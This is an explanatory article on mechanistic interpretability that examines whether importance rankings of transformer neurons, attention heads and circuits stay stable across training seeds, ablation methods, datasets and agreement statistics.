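# How stable are importance rankings of neurons and other network parts across training runs, ablation methods and datasets?

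## Units, ablation and importance scores

An importance ranking orders the parts of a trained neural network by how much the network's behaviour changes when a researcher removes or alters each one. Each scored part is called a unit, which can be a single neuron, a larger block, or a connection between blocks. Engineers use these rankings to shrink networks, and researchers use them to edit what a language model has stored or to explain how it arrives at an answer. These uses all assume that roughly the same units would rank highest if someone retrained the network, removed the units differently, or used other test examples. Most of the evidence on this assumption concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

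### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at every position, which token comes next. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for the running sum of the original vector and everything the layers have added to it.

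Each layer adds to the sum twice. The attention heads come first. A head moves information between positions: it gives a weight to each token up to the current one, mixes the vectors at those positions according to the weights, and adds the result at the current position. The heads of one layer run in parallel, and their outputs simply add up. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") comes next. It works on one position at a time, computes the activations of a large set of neurons from the updated vector, and adds a combination of their outputs. For layer $\ell$, leaving out a rescaling step,

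$$\tilde r_\ell = r_\ell + \sum_h a_{\ell,h}, \qquad r_{\ell+1} = \tilde r_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $r_\ell$ is the residual stream entering the layer, $a_{\ell,h}$ the output of head $h$, and $m_\ell$ the output of the MLP block. After the last layer a final matrix converts the sum into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function converts the logits into probabilities.

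GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, is tiny by current standards but still a popular test bed. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. These 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks are the model's components. Each MLP block has 3,072 neurons, so a ranking of neurons has almost 37,000 entries, compared with 156 for a ranking of components.

Because the outputs add, a researcher can overwrite one term and leave the rest of the sum unchanged. Later layers then compute from the altered sum, so the measured change includes any resulting differences in their outputs.

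### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a value that does not carry its normal signal, commonly in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes this choice as arbitrary because later units may depend on the unit's average output as a constant. Mean ablation inserts the unit's average activation over a reference set of inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this deletes the information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant. Resample ablation inserts the unit's activation from another input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that this method averages the effects of many such replacements, whereas mean ablation averages the activations.

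Activation patching is the same operation with a deliberately chosen contrasting input. Some authors also use the term for resample ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one unit with its saved value. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the unit carries information about the landmark. What the experiment can find depends on the contrasting input. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead pick out units that carry information about the language of the text.

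Inserting activations from the contrasting prompt into the normal run shows which units the behaviour needs, while inserting normal activations into the contrasting run shows which units are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that these two experiments can pick out different units.

### From an intervention to a score

An importance score is the difference between the behaviour with and without the intervention, averaged over examples:

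$$I(u) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[B_\theta(x_i) - B_\theta(x_i;\ a_u \leftarrow \tilde a_u)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for the test examples, $a_u$ for the activation of unit $u$, $\tilde a_u$ for its replacement, and $B$ for a measure of behaviour, where higher is better. A large positive score means that the behaviour depended on the unit, and a negative score means that the unit hindered it. Sorting the units by score gives the ranking. Running the network again for every unit takes a lot of compute when there are tens of thousands of units, so researchers often use attribution methods, which are formulas that estimate all the scores at once, usually from gradients.

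Three behaviour measures recur. Accuracy is the share of examples that the network gets right. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model assigned to each actual next token, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. Higher perplexity is worse, so the sign of the difference has to be flipped. Logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer.

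The standard task for measuring logit difference is indirect object identification (IOI), introduced by Wang and colleagues. The model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. On 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the repeated name, and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only about 80% accuracy for the same model on this task. Both figures may be right, because Wang and colleagues compared only the two names. A scoring rule that requires "Mary" to beat every other token would give a lower number, and different sentences could too.

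On a sentence where the logit difference is exactly 3.56, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John", since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$. Suppose that some head does nothing except lower the logit of any repeated name by 1. Zero-ablating that head cuts the difference to 2.56 and the ratio to about 13. The head's importance on this sentence is 1 if measured by logit difference, but 0 if measured by which of the two names is more probable, because "Mary" is still ahead. The second measure would also give 0 to a head that added 3.5 to the logit difference, but the maximum score to a head that added 3.6.

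Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit difference for exploratory work for this reason, and because units contribute to it roughly linearly. In contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But logit difference can mislead when the model already favours the wrong answer, because an intervention that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like an improvement.

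Wang and colleagues used the measure to find which heads act directly on the output. Heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 stood out (the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero). They are called "name movers" because they put most of their attention weight on "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, pushed the output away from the correct answer. The team worked backwards from these heads to assemble a circuit of 26 heads. A circuit is a small set of units and connections said to produce a particular behaviour. With the other heads mean-ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Researchers call this comparison faithfulness. Yet removing all the name movers together lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads compensated for the loss. A low score after ablation therefore does not prove that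 a unit had no effect in the intact model.

### Where ranking by ablation came from

The idea of silencing a neuron to learn what it does comes from neuroscience, where technical limits make it hard to silence single cells, as Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*. Artificial networks don't have these limits. Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, already computed the "relevance" of each unit and removed the least relevant ones. According to Reed and Marks's textbook *Neural Smithing* (1999), they defined relevance as the error with the unit removed minus the error with it in place. They estimated this difference from a derivative instead of removing every unit in turn, so theirs was in effect an attribution method.

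The current debate took shape in 2018. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether neurons with an obvious meaning matter more than others. They worked with image classifiers and gave each neuron a class selectivity,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the neuron's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{-max}$ its average on all the others. A neuron that fires for one class alone scores 1. They then zero-ablated the neurons (whole feature maps, in the convolutional networks) and recorded the effect on test loss. Selectivity turned out to be a poor guide to importance. The Spearman correlation, which compares two complete rankings on a scale from -1 to 1, was 0.095 in a small network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and -0.428 in a convolutional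 network trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10).

That result came partly from the choice of behaviour measure. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. When they ranked units by the worst drop in any one class, selective units tended to matter more, although Barrett and colleagues describe that correlation as relatively weak.

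Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ranked neurons by how variable their output is, how much it reveals about the class, and how sharply it separates one class from the rest. They tested each ranking by removing neurons cumulatively from the top or the bottom of the list, because redundancy hides the effect of removing just one. The rankings predicted the damage poorly when they covered the whole network. Within a single layer, the two class-related quantities did predict it, at least in networks with the common ReLU activation function. The results differ because deeper neurons individually carry more class information but are also more redundant, so pooling the layers mixes informative neurons that can be removed with little damage and less informative ones that cannot.

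In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) ranked neurons in pre-transformer translation systems and language models. One ranking used the weights of a classifier trained to read a linguistic property, such as part of speech, from the neurons. For the other, they trained three models on separate thirds of the data and ranked each neuron by its best correlation with any neuron in another model. Zeroing the top 50 neurons in this cross-model ranking lowered a translation system's BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. The ranking clearly found neurons that matter, but the method is based on the assumption that important neurons recur from one training run to the next, so its success is only indirect evidence that they do. Simpler rankings computed from one model's activations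 shared less than 10% of their top 50 neurons with the cross-model ranking.

### Three comparisons

Even when the behaviour measure stays fixed, a ranking can shift because other terms in the formula for $I(u)$ change. Retraining the network changes $\theta$, another ablation method changes $\tilde a_u$, and another dataset changes the examples $x_i$. Under mean or resample ablation, another dataset can also change $\tilde a_u$, because the replacement values come from data. We can't infer from a ranking's stability under one of these changes how stable it is under the other two.

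In pruning, engineers delete the lowest-ranked units so that a network can run on limited hardware. If the ranking changes between training runs, they cannot reuse one network's ranking for the next one they train. If it changes with the dataset, they may delete a unit whose use their examples did not reveal. Anyone who judged the bed unit by overall accuracy would make the same mistake.

Model editing changes selected weights to alter, for example, one stored fact. Someone who uses a ranking to choose where to edit needs it to hold for other phrasings of the fact, but even a ranking that does may not identify the best place to edit. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites work by Hase and colleagues in which the layer where patching located a fact did not predict the best layer to edit.

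The stakes are highest for safety claims. Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse engineering would help explain current safety problems and anticipate those of more powerful models. A developer might report that a few attention heads produce some harmful behaviour and that it has disabled them or is monitoring them. That report gives little assurance if ablating with a different replacement value would have identified other units. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, report a similar discrepancy in GPT-2 small. On a test of factual recall, the first MLP block ranked ninth of 24 groups of units under zero ablation but first under a score based on swapping in activations from similar prompts.

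### Two meanings of "seed"

Papers often report that a result held "across seeds", which can refer to two different experiments. A seed is a number that starts a random number generator. A training seed fixes the network's initial weights and, in many studies, the order of its training data, so changing it produces a new network. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in this sense. It released enough new runs to give ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, varying both the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) also measures the "seed stability" of attention heads across retrained models.

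A sampling seed determines which examples an analysis uses, without changing the network. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) derives "seed-specific circuits" under five random seeds, but within two already trained models of protein sequences. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2 small "across three seeds", which must be seeds for the analysis because OpenAI released that model with only one set of weights. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) also varies the seed of the analysis, repeating its tests of layer rankings under seeds 42, 43 and 44 on the released versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

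Agreement across sampling seeds means that an analyst who repeats the work on the same network will probably get a similar list. It doesn't show whether a second network trained in the same way would give a similar list.

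## Measuring whether two rankings agree

Suppose a researcher scores the importance of GPT-2 small's 156 components twice, on different test sentences each time. The two rankings will almost certainly differ, and how serious the difference looks depends on the statistic. Some statistics compare the whole ranking, some compare only the top, and some describe the spread of a single component's score.

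If no two units tie, the Spearman correlation between two rankings equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_u d_u^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of units and $d_u$ is the difference between the two ranks of unit $u$. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give -1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average.

Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked units in one list that are also among the $k$ highest in the other. The Jaccard index instead divides the number of shared units by the number that appear in either set:

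$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two sets of equal size share a fraction $f$ of their members, their Jaccard index is $J = f/(2-f)$. An index of 0.5 therefore means the sets share two thirds of their members, and 0.8 means they share 89%. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tentatively suggest an average index of 0.8 across bootstrap samples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

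The coefficient of variation of a unit's score is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. If a head's score averages 0.2 across sentences with a standard deviation of 0.1, the coefficient is 0.5. The average over 100 independent sentences varies ten times less, so its coefficient is 0.05, and readers need to know which of the two a study reports. The coefficient also becomes very large for units whose average score is near zero. It isn't enough to determine which of two units ranks higher, because with a coefficient of 0.05, scores of 0.20 and 0.21 are hard to tell apart, while 0.20 and 0.40 are easy.

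*A comparative study on feature selection for a risk prediction model* (2024) describes comparing every pair and averaging the results as the most popular approach for more than two rankings. The average can hide groups among the rankings. If ten analyses fall into two groups of five, with identical sets of top-ranked units within each group and no shared units between groups, the average Jaccard index is 0.44, the same as if every pair had that index.

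### Swapping six ranks

If the units at ranks 1 to 3 swap places with those at ranks 4 to 6, each of the six moves three places, and the squared differences add up to 54. The Spearman correlation between the original and new rankings is then $1 - 324/990 = 0.67$ for 10 units and $1 - 324/999{,}900 = 0.9997$ for 100 units. For the almost 37,000 neurons of GPT-2 small, it differs from 1 by less than one part in a hundred billion. In all three cases, the top-3 overlap is zero and the top-6 overlap is 100%.

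Top-k overlap can also be high when Spearman correlation is low. If the top 3 of 100 units keep their ranks and the other 97 are randomly reordered, the top-3 overlap is perfect but the Spearman correlation averages about 0.09.

Real rankings show milder versions of the same disagreement. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, scored the rows of the weight matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, where each row computes one output value of a layer. With one attribution method, scores from 8 and 128 text samples had a Spearman correlation of 0.913. But applying a 30% cut-off to both rankings selected sets with a Jaccard index of only 0.635, so about 22% of the members changed.

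Researchers therefore need to specify which part of the ranking they are testing. Someone looking for a circuit needs the top of the ranking to be stable, while an engineer who prunes the lowest 30% only needs the same units to stay in that group, in any order. A high Spearman correlation across thousands of units does not guarantee either kind of stability.

### Agreement by chance

Spearman correlation has the same chance level, zero, whatever the number of units. The chance level of the Jaccard index depends on how many units the researcher selects. Let two random sets each contain a fraction $q$ of $n$ units. A given unit belongs to both with probability $q^2$, so the expected intersection is $q^2n$. The union is the two set sizes minus the intersection, or $2qn - q^2n$ on average. Dividing one by the other gives

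$$E[J] \approx \frac{q^2 n}{2qn - q^2 n} = \frac{q}{2-q}$$

The result is approximate because the average of a ratio is not exactly the ratio of the averages. It is about 0.005 when each set contains 1% of the units, 0.05 at 10%, 0.18 at 30% and 0.33 at 50%. An index of 0.2 is therefore strong evidence that two top-1% sets agree, but almost no evidence that two top-30% sets do.

One remedy is an index that corrects for chance. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) defines this as having an expected value under random selection that does not depend on the number of items selected. Kuncheva's index, which *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) lists among the most widely accepted measures, has this property. For two sets of equal size it simplifies to $(f-q)/(1-q)$, which is 1 for identical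 sets and 0 on average for random ones. In the swap example, where $f = 0$ for the top 3, it equals -0.43 among 10 units and -0.03 among 100. The score is lower among 10 units because random sets would overlap more when each holds 30% of the units instead of 3%.

Small sets of neurons can overlap far more than chance predicts and still have few neurons in common. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) looked for a separate set of neurons that help to recognise the text written by each of several AI systems. The average Jaccard index between these sets was 0.073, which is 24 times the chance level of about 0.003, but two sets of equal size with that index share only 14% of their neurons.

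Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, makes the same point about circuits. Mahale searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published code. The average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.14, about 45 times the 0.003 expected by chance at the median circuit size of 200 connections out of 32,491. Yet the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections.

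Unequal set sizes also lower these figures. The index cannot exceed the smaller set's size divided by the larger set's size, and Mahale's circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. By the paper's counts, about 18% of all pairs combined a circuit of 10 connections with one of 10,000. Such a pair could not score above 0.001 even if the large circuit contained all of the small one. Some of the low overlap therefore reflects disagreement about how many connections to include, rather than which ones matter most.

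Circuit size can reverse a comparison with chance. Mahale turned each circuit into a standard statement about which layers produce the behaviour and how many components take part. The statements differed in 73% of pairs of discovered circuits and 68% of pairs of random circuits of matching sizes, so the discovered circuits looked less stable. But large random circuits touch every component and always lead to the same statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27% of pairs of discovered circuits and 42% of pairs of random ones.

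The formula for chance also assumes that every unit is equally likely to enter a set. Suppose two methods each select 10% of a network's units, drawn at random from its later half. Their expected Jaccard index is 0.11, double the usual chance level, although they agree only on depth. A fairer baseline uses random sets with the same number of units from each layer and of each type as the sets being compared.

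Rankings also agree more when they are computed from overlapping data. *RACE* (2026) ranked neurons of the model Qwen3-4B on programming problems and compared rankings from subsets with the ranking from all 378 problems. For the top 1% of MLP neurons, the Jaccard index rose from 0.58 with 10 problems to 0.92 with 300. Since those 300 problems made up most of the full set, rankings from two separate sets of 300 would probably agree less.

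### Ties and near-ties

Top-k overlap and the Jaccard index ignore the distances between scores. Suppose the third and fourth units score 0.300 and 0.299. A change of 0.002 in one score can swap them, which lowers the Jaccard index of the top-3 sets from 1 to 0.5. But if the first unit scores 0.9, a change of 0.1 in its score doesn't change the set. Méloux and colleagues describe this as a step where circuit discovery can amplify small fluctuations in scores into large structural differences.

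Comparing several cut-offs can help show whether a result depends on the cut-off chosen. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for neurons that matter to different tasks. At every cut-off, tasks from the same cognitive domain shared more neurons than tasks from different domains, but the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain sharing fell from 5.4 for the top 0.05% of neurons to 1.4 for the top 5%. Part of this fall is arithmetic, since any two sets overlap more as they fill more of the network.

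Exact ties are common when many units have no measurable effect. Researchers usually give tied units the average of the ranks they occupy and then compute an ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks, because the short formula for $\rho$ doesn't hold when there are ties. Software that instead breaks ties by a unit's position in the network creates false agreement, because it puts the units with no measurable effect in the same order in both rankings.

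### Confidence statements for ranks and top-k sets

Statisticians have methods for quantifying confidence in a ranking, mostly developed for the input features of prediction models. The methods also apply to units, because a unit's importance score is likewise an average over examples. *Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2023) shows how a ranking can change from sample to sample, using a model that predicts bicycle rentals. With samples of 50 observations, two features (the month and whether it was a working day) appeared in one order 69% of the time and in the other order 29%.

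Their method tests every pair of features for a difference in average score, and tightens the significance threshold to account for the number of tests. If rank 1 is the most important, a feature's best possible rank is one more than the number of features that significantly beat it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of features minus the number it significantly beats. These two ranks form an interval, and the method ensures with a chosen confidence, for example 95%, that every interval contains its feature's true rank, which is the rank an infinite sample would give. Features that truly tie share a range of ranks. In a dataset with 118 features, 31 had zero importance, so each of them received the interval from 88 to 118.

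The intervals also yield a top-k set, which contains every feature whose best possible rank is $k$ or better. This set may have more than $k$ members when the data cannot separate the candidates. Resampling the data and recording the spread of each rank is not a safe substitute, since such intervals missed true ranks too often in some of Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations. Their own method gave intervals that were wider than necessary, covering the true ranks almost 100% of the time when the target was 90%. This would be a problem for neurons because ranking them involves so many tests. Ranking the components of GPT-2 small takes about 24,000 one-sided tests, but ranking its neurons takes about 1.4 billion, and correcting for that many requires very strong evidence in each test.

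Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, get more power by testing only the order that the researcher observed. One procedure tests whether the top-ranked feature is really more important than all the others. If it is, the procedure moves to the second feature and continues down the ranking until a test fails. Another procedure fixes $K$ in advance and tests whether every feature in the top-$K$ set is more important than every feature outside it, regardless of the order within the set.

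Goldwasser and Hooker also estimate how many samples it takes to separate two features $i$ and $j$:

$$n' = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)$$

Here $\hat\phi_i$ and $\hat\phi_j$ are the average scores, $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ the standard deviations of the individual scores, and $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for an error rate $\alpha$ of 5%. If two units score 0.50 and 0.45 on average and both standard deviations are 0.5, the formula gives about 770 examples. Halving the gap quadruples the number to about 3,070. On a credit-scoring dataset, the procedure could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at this error rate.

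The theory behind these tests assumes that different features' scores are independent, but ablation scores usually are not, because researchers ablate every unit on the same sentences. Goldwasser and Hooker found that their tests' error rates stayed within the limit under mild correlation. Neuhof and Benjamini avoid the assumption by comparing two features on each observation.

In each case the guarantee covers only the source of randomness the researcher sampled. If the observations are test sentences, a confirmed rank is the rank the same network would get from unlimited sentences of the same kind. Neuhof and Benjamini also tried the method with whole models as observations, each trained on a new sample of data, and the ranking was still uncertain with ten models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims instead to guarantee that a circuit stays the same under any change to the dataset up to a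 stated size.

### Four properties called stability

*On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) defines stability as robustness to the sampling of the data and to randomness in the algorithm. Neural network researchers use the word more loosely, for at least four properties.

| Property | What the researcher changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
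| Low sampling variance | The sample of examples behind the average score | Network, method, kind of example |
| Robustness to method | The replacement value, attribution formula or selection rule | Network, examples |
| Consistency across examples | The single example behind each ranking | Network, method |
| Replication in a retrained network | The training seed | Architecture, training procedure, method, examples |

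A ranking can have low sampling variance even if it is inconsistent across examples. Suppose unit A scores 1 on half of the sentences and 0 on the rest, unit B does the reverse, and unit C scores 0.4 on all of them. The averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so almost every new sample of a thousand sentences will put A and B in the top two. But on each individual sentence, the top two are C and either A or B. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measure consistency across examples directly. They take the top-scoring units for each example, find those that recur in at least half of the examples, and compute what share of an average example's set these units make up.

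Robustness to the choice of method is a separate property. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) ranks the tasks in a model's training data by their influence on its behaviour, and notes that two formulas can each give reproducible rankings but disagree about which tasks matter. Li and Subramani found such disagreement between two attribution methods applied to the components of language models. The two sets of scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.36. Even a single method can give consistent rankings under one kind of change but not another. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) studied automated scores for how well a text explains what a feature inside a network responds to. One type of score ranked the features consistently under paraphrasing, but less consistently than chance when the researchers repeated the random draw.

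None of these properties shows that a ranking is causally valid, i.e. that intervening on the highly ranked units changes the behaviour more than intervening on the others. Ranking units by their position in the network would give perfect agreement across samples, examples and training runs without measuring importance. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) scores the reliability of an explanation as $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in the explanation after a small disturbance. A formula that always returned the same numbers would score a perfect 1, and the paper presents the score as a complement to causal analysis. Li and Subramani found that the same components recurred across examples of a Boolean logic task, but removing them did little more damage than removing random components of the same types. Eswar and colleagues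 found that some highly reproducible rankings were among the least causally valid. Disagreement does not prove a ranking wrong either, because two networks trained from different seeds may depend on different units.

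## Rankings across training runs

If a researcher ranks the neurons in one MLP block and neuron 417 comes first, that tells us nothing about neuron 417 in a network trained from another seed. The numbers only record the order in which the software stores the neurons, and this order makes no difference to what the network computes. An MLP block computes

$$m(x) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x + b_{in}) + b_{out}$$

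where each neuron has its own row of $W_{in}$, entry of $b_{in}$ and column of $W_{out}$, and the function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. Let the matrix $P$ put the neurons in a new order. Reordering all three together gives

$$W_{out}P^{\top}\sigma(PW_{in}x + Pb_{in}) + b_{out} = W_{out}P^{\top}P\,\sigma(W_{in}x + b_{in}) + b_{out} = m(x)$$

because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity matrix. Researchers call this property permutation symmetry. The 3,072 neurons of one block in GPT-2 small have 3,072! equivalent orderings, a number with more than 9,000 digits. The heads within a layer have the same symmetry because their outputs simply add up. Layers don't, because they run one after another.

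Reordering a network's neurons changes their numbers but not their importance scores. Neuron numbers also don't identify matching neurons across independent training runs, because the random starting weights and training procedure don't favour any number within a layer. When scores from two runs are matched by neuron number, their Spearman correlation within a layer is therefore zero on average, however similar the networks are. Across a whole network it can be positive, but only because both runs depend more on some layers than on others.

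When a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer is retrained, different heads can take on the same roles. In the model described in *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025), head 0:5 attends to the current token, and 0:1 and 0:4 attend to the previous one. Heads 1:6 and 1:7 are induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. In a retrained copy described in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), head 0:6 attends to the current token, 0:0 and 0:3 attend to the previous one, and 1:1 and 1:3 do the induction. The number of heads per role also varies. Of four training runs, two produced two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while the other two produced only one of each.

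The same heads can have the same role in different runs if the runs share starting weights that already contain the circuit. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) trained the same 144-head network body under three seeds that changed the initial token vectors, the data order and the tokenizer. When the body started with random weights, the three runs had no induction head in common. When it already had an induction circuit from earlier training, the sets of induction heads had Jaccard indices of 0.83 to 0.87, and the heads shared by all three runs were exactly the induction heads that were in the body at the start.

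In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) trained a 16-head transformer five times to recognise particle jets from top quarks, and zero-ablated each head. The same six heads, identified by number, ranked highest in all five runs. The top two scores, 1.49 and 1.47, had standard deviations of only about 0.05 across runs. Rai and Ganguly take this as evidence that the circuit reflects the task and the data instead of the random start. However, such a match would be unlikely if the runs had independent starting weights. Two of the six heads are in the first layer, which has four heads and therefore six possible pairs, so the chance that all four later runs would match the first run's pair is 1 in 1,296. The runs may have shared their starting weights, in which case the result is weak evidence that rankings stay stable when a model is retrained from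 scratch.

### What researchers can compare instead

Researchers can still compare the total importance of each layer, because a layer has the same position in every run. They can also compare how concentrated importance is, for example by measuring the share of the total held by the top 1% of units. Both measures are easy to compute, but two runs could match on both even if their important units did quite different things.

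Researchers can also pair units that behave alike in the two runs and compare the importance scores within each pair. This comes closest to comparing rankings, but the result depends on the pairing method. Leaving out units without a good partner will probably overestimate stability, because those units are the most likely to differ. Another approach is to test whether both networks carry out the same steps, regardless of which units perform them. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) calls this "algorithmic universality", and uses "implementation universality" for networks whose individual units have the same specialised functions.

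### Universal neurons

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that activate on the same inputs in different training runs. They took five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, trained from different seeds, and recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron $i$ in one network, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and subtracted a baseline:

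$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_{j}\rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_{j}\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big)$$

Here $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of network $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is that correlation after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer together. The baseline is needed because the highest of nearly 100,000 correlations will be fairly high by chance. The team called a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ exceeded 0.5.

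In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small. A universal neuron usually had a close match in every other network, typically at a similar depth. These neurons also tend to have large weights. Because training penalises large weights, Gurnee and colleagues infer that universal neurons are important, but this is less direct evidence than ablation would give.

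With percentages this low, a comparison of well-matched neurons would cover only a small part of the network. The percentages could understate how much the networks share, because two networks could hold the same information but mix it differently across their neurons, and a search for one-to-one partners would miss it. They also depend on the cut-off, for which Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled value.

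In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed universal neurons through training in five GPT-2 small networks. Using 5 million tokens of text, they compared one reference network with each of the other four at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% to 5.7%. The final share was 11.3% with a cut-off of 0.4 and 2.4% with a cut-off of 0.6. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint remained so at the next. In the last two layers more than 90% did, while layers 3 to 5 changed more.

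Nandan and colleagues then zero-ablated all the universal neurons together and, separately, all the others. Removing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing the rest changed them very little. The effect of removing universal neurons was by far the largest in the first layer. They conclude that universal neurons are core parts of what the model has learned. Taken literally, though, the result means that GPT-2 small barely needs about 95% of its MLP neurons. That would be astonishing, and the paper doesn't explain it, so the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it. The experiment also compares two groups of neurons, so it can't show whether the highest-ranked universal neurons in one network also rank highest in another.

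### Matching attention heads across 1,210 networks

The largest comparison of attention heads is *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (February 2026), for which Bali, Stanley and colleagues trained 26 architectures. Of these, 24 combine 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP blocks, and with one of two optimisers. They trained each of these architectures 50 times on 2 billion tokens. They trained the other two, both versions of GPT-2 small, five times each on 9 billion tokens.

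Their method avoids the numbering problem by comparing attention patterns. For a given prompt, a head's pattern is a table of how much weight each token gives to each earlier token and to itself. Its rows and columns are tokens, so they mean the same thing in every network. The stability of head $h$ in network $m$ is

$$S_h^{(m)} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\ \max_{h'}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal P}\cos\!\big(A_h^{m}(p),\,A_{h'}^{n}(p)\big)$$

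where $N$ is the number of training runs, $\mathcal P$ a set of 100 prompts, $A_h^m(p)$ the pattern written out as one long vector, and $h'$ any head in the same layer of network $n$. For each other network, the formula takes the head with the most similar average pattern, and then averages those best similarities. A score of 1 means that every other run has a head with an identical pattern.

Stability was high in early and late layers and lower in between. In the model with 8 layers, 8 heads per layer and MLP blocks, stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models, and in the 8- and 12-layer models the least stable layer was always between 40% and 80% of the way through. When the researchers allowed matches in any layer, most heads still matched one at the same depth, although middle-layer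 heads more often matched one in a neighbouring layer.

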